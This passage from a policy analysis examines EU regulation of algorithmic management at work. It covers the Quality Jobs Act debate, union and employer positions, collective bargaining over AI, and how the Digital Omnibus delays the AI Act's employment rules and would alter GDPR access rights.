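The European Parliament took a modest approach to consultation. It would treat the introduction or updating of a system that affects pay, evaluation, tasks or hours as a substantial change in work organisation under the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. Employers could then no longer argue that new software is too minor to discuss. But the recommendations would not change the directive's exemptions for smaller workplaces, and consultation only obliges an employer to discuss a plan with representatives. ETUC (2025)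 had asked for mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy AI and a right for workers to overturn the system's decisions.

The Commission answered on 10 March 2026. It repeated its general commitment to respond to such resolutions with a legislative act, but made this depend on the outcome of talks with the social partners. It then stressed enforcing existing law and spoke of "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source called the answer "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

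Any new rules now seem likely to come in the Quality Jobs Act, a wider labour law initiative that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. The Commission must consult unions and employers before proposing such a law. Twelve trade union and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first round that winter, and the second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Algorithmic management is the first of five subjects in the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). ETUC thought the second-phase consultation paper identified the right problems but too often proposed guidance or awareness-raising. ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, insisted on binding legislation in a statement that industriAll Europe republished.

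UNI Europa wants binding rules too. Its director of politics and EU affairs, David Espinosa Gutiérrez, said in November 2026 that the 2024 Platform Work Directive gives good protection to people who work through apps, but that "we need common rules for all sectors". He was speaking to Finunions, the Brussels office of the Finnish unions, which published the interview as *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026).

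The proposal had still not appeared on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The construction workers' federation EFBWW, one of the organisers, listed limits on subcontracting, rules for labour intermediaries and stronger inspections as the main demands. Algorithmic management has to compete with these for a place in the Act. According to Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped for adoption in early December.

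### Whether existing law is enough

Employers think existing EU law is sufficient. Six days before Parliament's vote, a group of business associations urged MEPs to reject the legislative recommendations. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025) lists the laws that already apply, including the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the directives on consultation, working time and equal treatment. The associations argue that companies are still spending money to comply with these laws, and that another layer would create duplication and slow the adoption of AI. They want clear guidance and enforcement first.

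BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' confederation, proposes a single tool that gathers the existing requirements. It rejects the Platform Work Directive as a model, because legislators designed that law for a very specific type of company. It also warns that algorithmic management, which extends well beyond AI, is already part of companies' routines, and that new rules would disrupt those routines.

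Employers can point to some evidence that European workers are better protected than others. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites an OECD survey which found that 67% of firms in the United States use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law. But most of the tools in the survey are not AI, and the AI Act's rules on employment systems do not apply until December 2027, so any effect of the law must come mostly from older labour and privacy laws.

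The reply to employers is that each law on their list leaves something out. Aloisi and De Stefano, two labour law scholars, point out that the Platform Work Directive protects only platform workers and that the AI Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. The GDPR limits what an employer may do with personal data, but a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, notes that the AI Act also places much lighter obligations on employers than on providers. BusinessEurope's remark that algorithmic management extends beyond AI rather supports this case, since it means that even full enforcement of the AI Act would leave many tools untouched.

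The extent of the harm these gaps cause is less certain. Finunions cites Eurofound research in which 19% of EU workers said software monitors their performance and 18% said it allocates their tasks. Parliament's resolution puts these figures at 26.5% and 27.4%. Both sets of figures come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Eurofound links software monitoring to more stress and poorer health and well-being. A connection with work pressure is plausible, but the link does not prove that the software is the cause, because employers may monitor jobs that were already hard.

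The figures on how much employers tell workers can support either side. In an EU survey cited by ETUC (2026), 62% of workers knew that their employer used digital technologies to manage them, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation and 6% had seen the results of the automated analysis. The GDPR already gives people a right of access to their personal data, so employers can fairly say that part of the problem is enforcement. But better enforcement would not require employers to discuss the software with staff before buying it, and employers have answered this part of the unions' case least well.

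The claim that worker involvement slows companies down also looks doubtful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from new technology. However, the sample is small, and Germany has strong works councils.

### Negotiating over the software

UNI Europa has put much of its effort into collective bargaining. Since 2023 it has worked with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation and two research organisations, WageIndicator and CELSI, to collect service-sector agreements that deal with AI. The partners publish the clauses on a dashboard so that a union about to negotiate can see what others have won. The project also produced UNI Europa's 2024 survey of its affiliates.

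One argument for bargaining is speed. Oliver Philipp of the foundation, interviewed in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), said that regulation is slow and enforcement slower still, while negotiators can act quickly at local level. The Platform Work Directive supports his point. Member states had two years to put it into national law. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so just before the deadline of 2 December 2026. Even if the Commission proposes new rules this month, retail and call-centre staff may wait years for them.

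Bargaining can also avoid the problem of definitions. Birte Dedden, who directs UNI Europa's IT and telecoms sector, said in the same interview that recent Italian agreements name specific technologies, such as AI agents in contact centres, chatbots and scheduling algorithms, and set rules for each. The safeguards she described include limits on surveillance, transparency about decisions and a right to human oversight. When a clause names chatbots, the two sides do not need to establish whether a new chatbot is AI or high-risk, or argue over whether it is important enough to consult on, as they would under a general promise to consult.

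Spain has taken a broader approach. Dedden attributes the country's wave of new clauses to a national framework that requires all new collective agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation. This rule makes the subject hard for either side to avoid, but a vague clause could satisfy it.

The clauses that would give workers the most control are harder to win. Unions in the 2024 survey named the right to challenge automated decisions among their priorities, but Philipp said agreements often lack it. He said they also often lack training and access to outside data experts. Euronews reported that unions cannot afford to hire such experts themselves, which leaves negotiators unable to check what an employer says about its system. Philipp also warned that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

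The larger weakness is coverage. Dedden said that unions in Central and Eastern Europe often have no time for training on AI because they are busy with strikes and their own survival. Many of the smallest firms also have no union to negotiate with and fall below the thresholds for consultation. Yet in an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones already used AI or algorithmic management. A sector-wide agreement can cover the smallest firms where national law extends it to every employer in the sector, but a union must first be strong enough to get one.

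EU law puts some pressure on governments to widen collective bargaining coverage. Under the 2022 directive on minimum wages, a member state in which collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers must draw up a plan to promote bargaining, though it does not have to reach 80%. BusinessEurope wants social partners to settle job quality between themselves, but it strongly opposes a mandatory coverage threshold in the Quality Jobs Act because it believes this would infringe their freedom to contract. Talks at EU level are not a sure solution either. Unions and employers negotiated over telework and the right to disconnect for 13 months in 2022 and 2023, but ETUC says the employers withdrew at the final stage.

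Bargaining also needs legal support. As Espinosa Gutiérrez put it, workers have no genuine opportunity to negotiate without information, and an employer that does not have to disclose a system can leave it off the agenda. For staff in a small shop with no union and no sector agreement, the most useful parts of Parliament's text are those a worker can use alone, such as written information about the software, a human decision on dismissal and the right to ask for a review.

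## The Digital Omnibus and the delay of workplace AI rules

The AI Act's rules for software that hires or manages workers were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One half of the package, the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The other half, the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and other data laws.

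### Why the Commission wanted more time

The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. The European Commission warned in its explanatory memorandum that compliance would cost companies more if the duties took effect before the standards and authorities were in place.

A four-week call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 513 responses. Several business representatives wanted later dates, but non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for them, according to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Small firms asked for guidance and simpler ways to comply rather than changes to the law.

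The Commission proposed that the rules for employment systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council preferred to fix the date at 2 December 2027. A fixed date lets companies and regulators plan, but it also means the rules cannot start sooner if the standards are ready.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
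|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for employment systems | Six months after support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI literacy | No duty on companies; the Commission and member states encourage training | Companies take steps to improve it | Companies take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class | No registration | Simplified registration | Registration with two fewer entries |
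| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act's direct rules | Lighter duties for products with their own safety laws | Moves to the Machinery Regulation |

The European Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June.

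### Training, registration and sensitive data

The 2024 Act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI know enough about it. Under the new Article 4, companies must only "support the development" of that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level. A regulator can still ask what training a company has offered, but will find it harder to object that staff learned too little from it. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether, but Parliament and the Council kept it in this weaker form.

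The Commission estimated that the AI Omnibus would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, of which €222.75 million would come from changing the AI literacy duty. Companies still have a literacy duty, so the real saving is probably smaller.

Registration in the EU database lets outsiders see when a provider has exempted its own system from the high-risk class. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, broadly supported the AI Omnibus but did not want the provider's decision to remain purely internal. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed deleting the registration requirement.

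The adopted law keeps registration but removes two entries that the 2024 text required on the form: a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. A union official who looks up a CV-sorting tool will therefore see which exemption the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. The provider must still document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask for it, but unions have no right to do so.

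The Omnibus also makes a less noticed change to the rules on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or trade union membership. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, including employers, and to other AI systems. A company could use it to check whether software marks down agents with a foreign accent. UNI Europa had asked in 2021 for assessment data broken down by ethnicity so that unions could check for bias. But employers do not have to run such checks, and Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, so a union would probably have to rely on the employer's own findings.

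### A call centre during the delay

Suppose a private company installs software in its call centre in December 2026. The software transcribes and scores every call, and agents with high scores get first choice of shifts. This would be a high-risk system under the Act's list, because it evaluates workers and allocates work based on their individual behaviour. The provider could not exempt it, because the system profiles people.

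The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, so the software may not infer from an agent's voice that she is bored or irritated. The company must also already support the AI literacy of the team leaders who operate the software. This duty, in Article 4, probably does not cover agents whom the software only scores, since the article refers to people who deal with "the operation and use" of AI.

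Other laws fill part of the gap. The AI Omnibus leaves the GDPR in place, so an agent can still ask for the personal data behind her score. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. That restriction would clearly apply if the software dismissed her, but it is less certain that a run of bad shifts would be serious enough. If the workplace is large enough and has employee representatives, national consultation law may require the company to discuss the software with them.

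The remaining protections do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require the provider to manage the software's risks, test its data for bias or design it so that a person can oversee it. It also does not require the company to appoint a trained overseer or to tell agents and their representatives about the software before using it.

The AI Omnibus does not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, does not apply to employment systems until December 2027. An agent who asks for an explanation now can expect the company to reply that her case is not yet covered.

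The missing protections may not arrive in December 2027 either. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before that date unless its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to every unit of the same type and model. If the provider sells its first copy in 2026, a second call centre could buy the unchanged software in 2029 and still fall outside the rules. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems, but with a cut-off of August 2026, so the delay extends the exemption to products released in the following 16 months.

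The effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers update software often, and replacing the model that scores the calls would probably qualify. Smaller updates are harder to judge, and providers have an incentive to call them minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, which gives agents on a city council's helpline a firm date that agents in a private call centre don't have.

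### The late change on machinery

The Commission's proposal left machinery under the Act's direct rules. Parliament wanted to move laws on several kinds of product from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Council resisted, and talks broke down over this in late April, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Germany pressed for the change. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised German chief executives that he would seek an exemption for industrial AI where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The compromise moved only machinery to Section B.

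On 6 May, the day before the deal, the manufacturing federation industriAll Europe wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. Its letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), objected to several proposals that the federation thought would weaken safeguards for workers. After the deal, industriAll Europe called the outcome "a dangerous turning point". It argued that Section A applies the strictest AI safety duties automatically across the EU, and that moving machinery to Section B would leave workers with weaker and more fragmented protection. It also saw the move as part of a pattern, since legislators had cut the number of machine categories that need an outside safety assessment from 25 to six when they revised the EU's machinery rules in 2023.

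ETUC argued in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026) that the exemption was unnecessary because the AI Act already had mechanisms to spare companies from doing the same paperwork twice.

The new law partly addresses this criticism. The Commission must write the AI Act's safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, at a level of protection "consistent with" the Act's, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules start applying to AI in other products, such as lifts and toys, on the same date, so machinery workers face no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. Two ETUC officers, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, were not reassured. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, they argued that people can be seriously injured or killed when AI replaces a mechanical safeguard and then fails.

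IndustriAll Europe also feared a narrower definition of "safety component", the term used to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The new text excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency but still includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so much of the protection remains in the legal text.

A less visible loss concerns employers' duty under Article 26 to tell workers about high-risk systems. Recital 42 does not include that article among the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules. This could affect UNI Europa's members too, since postal depots and cleaning firms use automated machines. If a machine's software also evaluates the people who work beside it, that use should still count as high-risk under the Act's employment rules.

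### Unions against the AI Omnibus

UNI Europa seems to have said nothing publicly about the Digital Omnibus. In a joint statement in November 2025, 127 signatories urged the Commission not to reopen the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. They included the public services federation EPSU and the Austrian trade union confederation ÖGB, but not UNI Europa.

ETUC asked the Commission to withdraw the whole package. In its *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025), Isabelle Schömann said that protecting workers' personal data "is not a regulatory burden" and that none of the proposals would make Europe more competitive. After Parliament's vote in March, ETUC welcomed the literacy duty but objected to amendments that it thought weakened workers' safety. By then, it was citing the AI Omnibus as a reason for separate legislation on AI at work, in a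 statement that industriAll Europe republished.

The Commission could answer the charge of lost protection by saying that it had asked for more time and had not proposed to remove any employment system from the high-risk list or weaken the requirements for those systems. This is a fair defence for providers. A company cannot easily test software against an unfinished standard, and rushed compliance might have produced more paperwork than safety.

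The defence is much weaker for employers' duty to inform workers. A manager needs no technical standard to tell agents that software will score their calls. Parliament and the Council still postponed this duty with the rest, and their reasons in the law's recitals concern standards, guidance, national authorities and costs. They could have kept its original date, but some employers would then have had to decide for themselves whether their software was high-risk while the Commission's guidelines were still a draft.

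Unions and their allies also criticised the way the Commission prepared the package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was making far-reaching changes through a fast procedure meant for technical ones. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options it could usefully compare, though it did publish a staff paper estimating the savings.

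That claim is hard to accept because Parliament and the Council went on to choose between a movable and a fixed date, between a literacy duty for companies and one for governments, and between requiring registration and not requiring it. An impact assessment could have compared these options. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) adds that the savings estimates were one-sided and that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

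ETUC went further and cited the EU Ombudsman, who had found maladministration the day before in the Commission's approach to earlier fast-tracked proposals, on subjects such as corporate sustainability and farming. The finding supports ETUC's general complaint about the Commission's methods, but it did not cover the digital package.

The evidence only partly supports ETUC's claim that the Commission gave in to American pressure. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and had asked for the same fixed dates that the legislators adopted. But those dates were already the outer limits in the Commission's proposal, so they do not show that CCIA got its way. CCIA also wanted much more than a delay. It told Euronews in November that the proposal should have raised the computing power threshold at which the Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic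 risk, and after the deal in May it called the postponement the "bare minimum". The machinery exemption was mainly a success for European manufacturers. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it but complained that makers of medical devices would still face overlapping rules.

SMEunited, which represents small European businesses, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until standards and official guidance were available. Without that help, a small provider with no legal department probably finds the Act harder to interpret than a multinational does. The delay therefore helps small European firms as well as large American companies, but call-centre agents and shop staff have to wait longer for the rules' protections.

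### The Data Omnibus and workers' access to their data

During the delay, the agent in the example depends heavily on the GDPR, which the Data Omnibus would change. Workers can use the GDPR's right of access to find out how an employer scored them. A union can then compare several members' answers to work out how a system behaves.

The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers sometimes complain that former employees make broad requests only to put pressure on them in a dispute, and the change would give them a way to resist these requests. But a worker who wants her call scores to contest a dismissal also has a purpose beyond data protection. The proposal does not treat every such request as an abuse, but an employer could refuse and leave her to complain to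 a regulator or go to court. Under current law, people do not have to give a reason for a request, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in the case of a patient who wanted his dental records for a possible claim against the dentist.

A second change concerns decisions made by software alone, which the GDPR allows where they are necessary for a contract. The Commission wants to make clear that such a decision can be necessary even if a person could have made it. An employer might then argue that automatic shift allocation is necessary to carry out employment contracts, even though a manager could draw up the rota. The GDPR's safeguards for such decisions, including the right to ask for human intervention, would remain.

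Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour law analysis by Michele Molè of the University of Groningen, argues that loosening data rules is "hardly a neutral approach", because workers cannot meaningfully control where their data goes. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the package as deregulation that weakens workers' data rights. The Commission presents it as simplification that keeps the objectives of existing laws. The critics have the stronger argument on access requests, because the change would give employers a new ground for refusing information that workers can obtain today.

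Parliament and the Council dealt with the AI half of the Digital Omnibus first because the August deadline was close. The Data Omnibus was still a proposal when the Council completed the AI half on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Workers keep their existing right of access until the legislators adopt the Data Omnibus.
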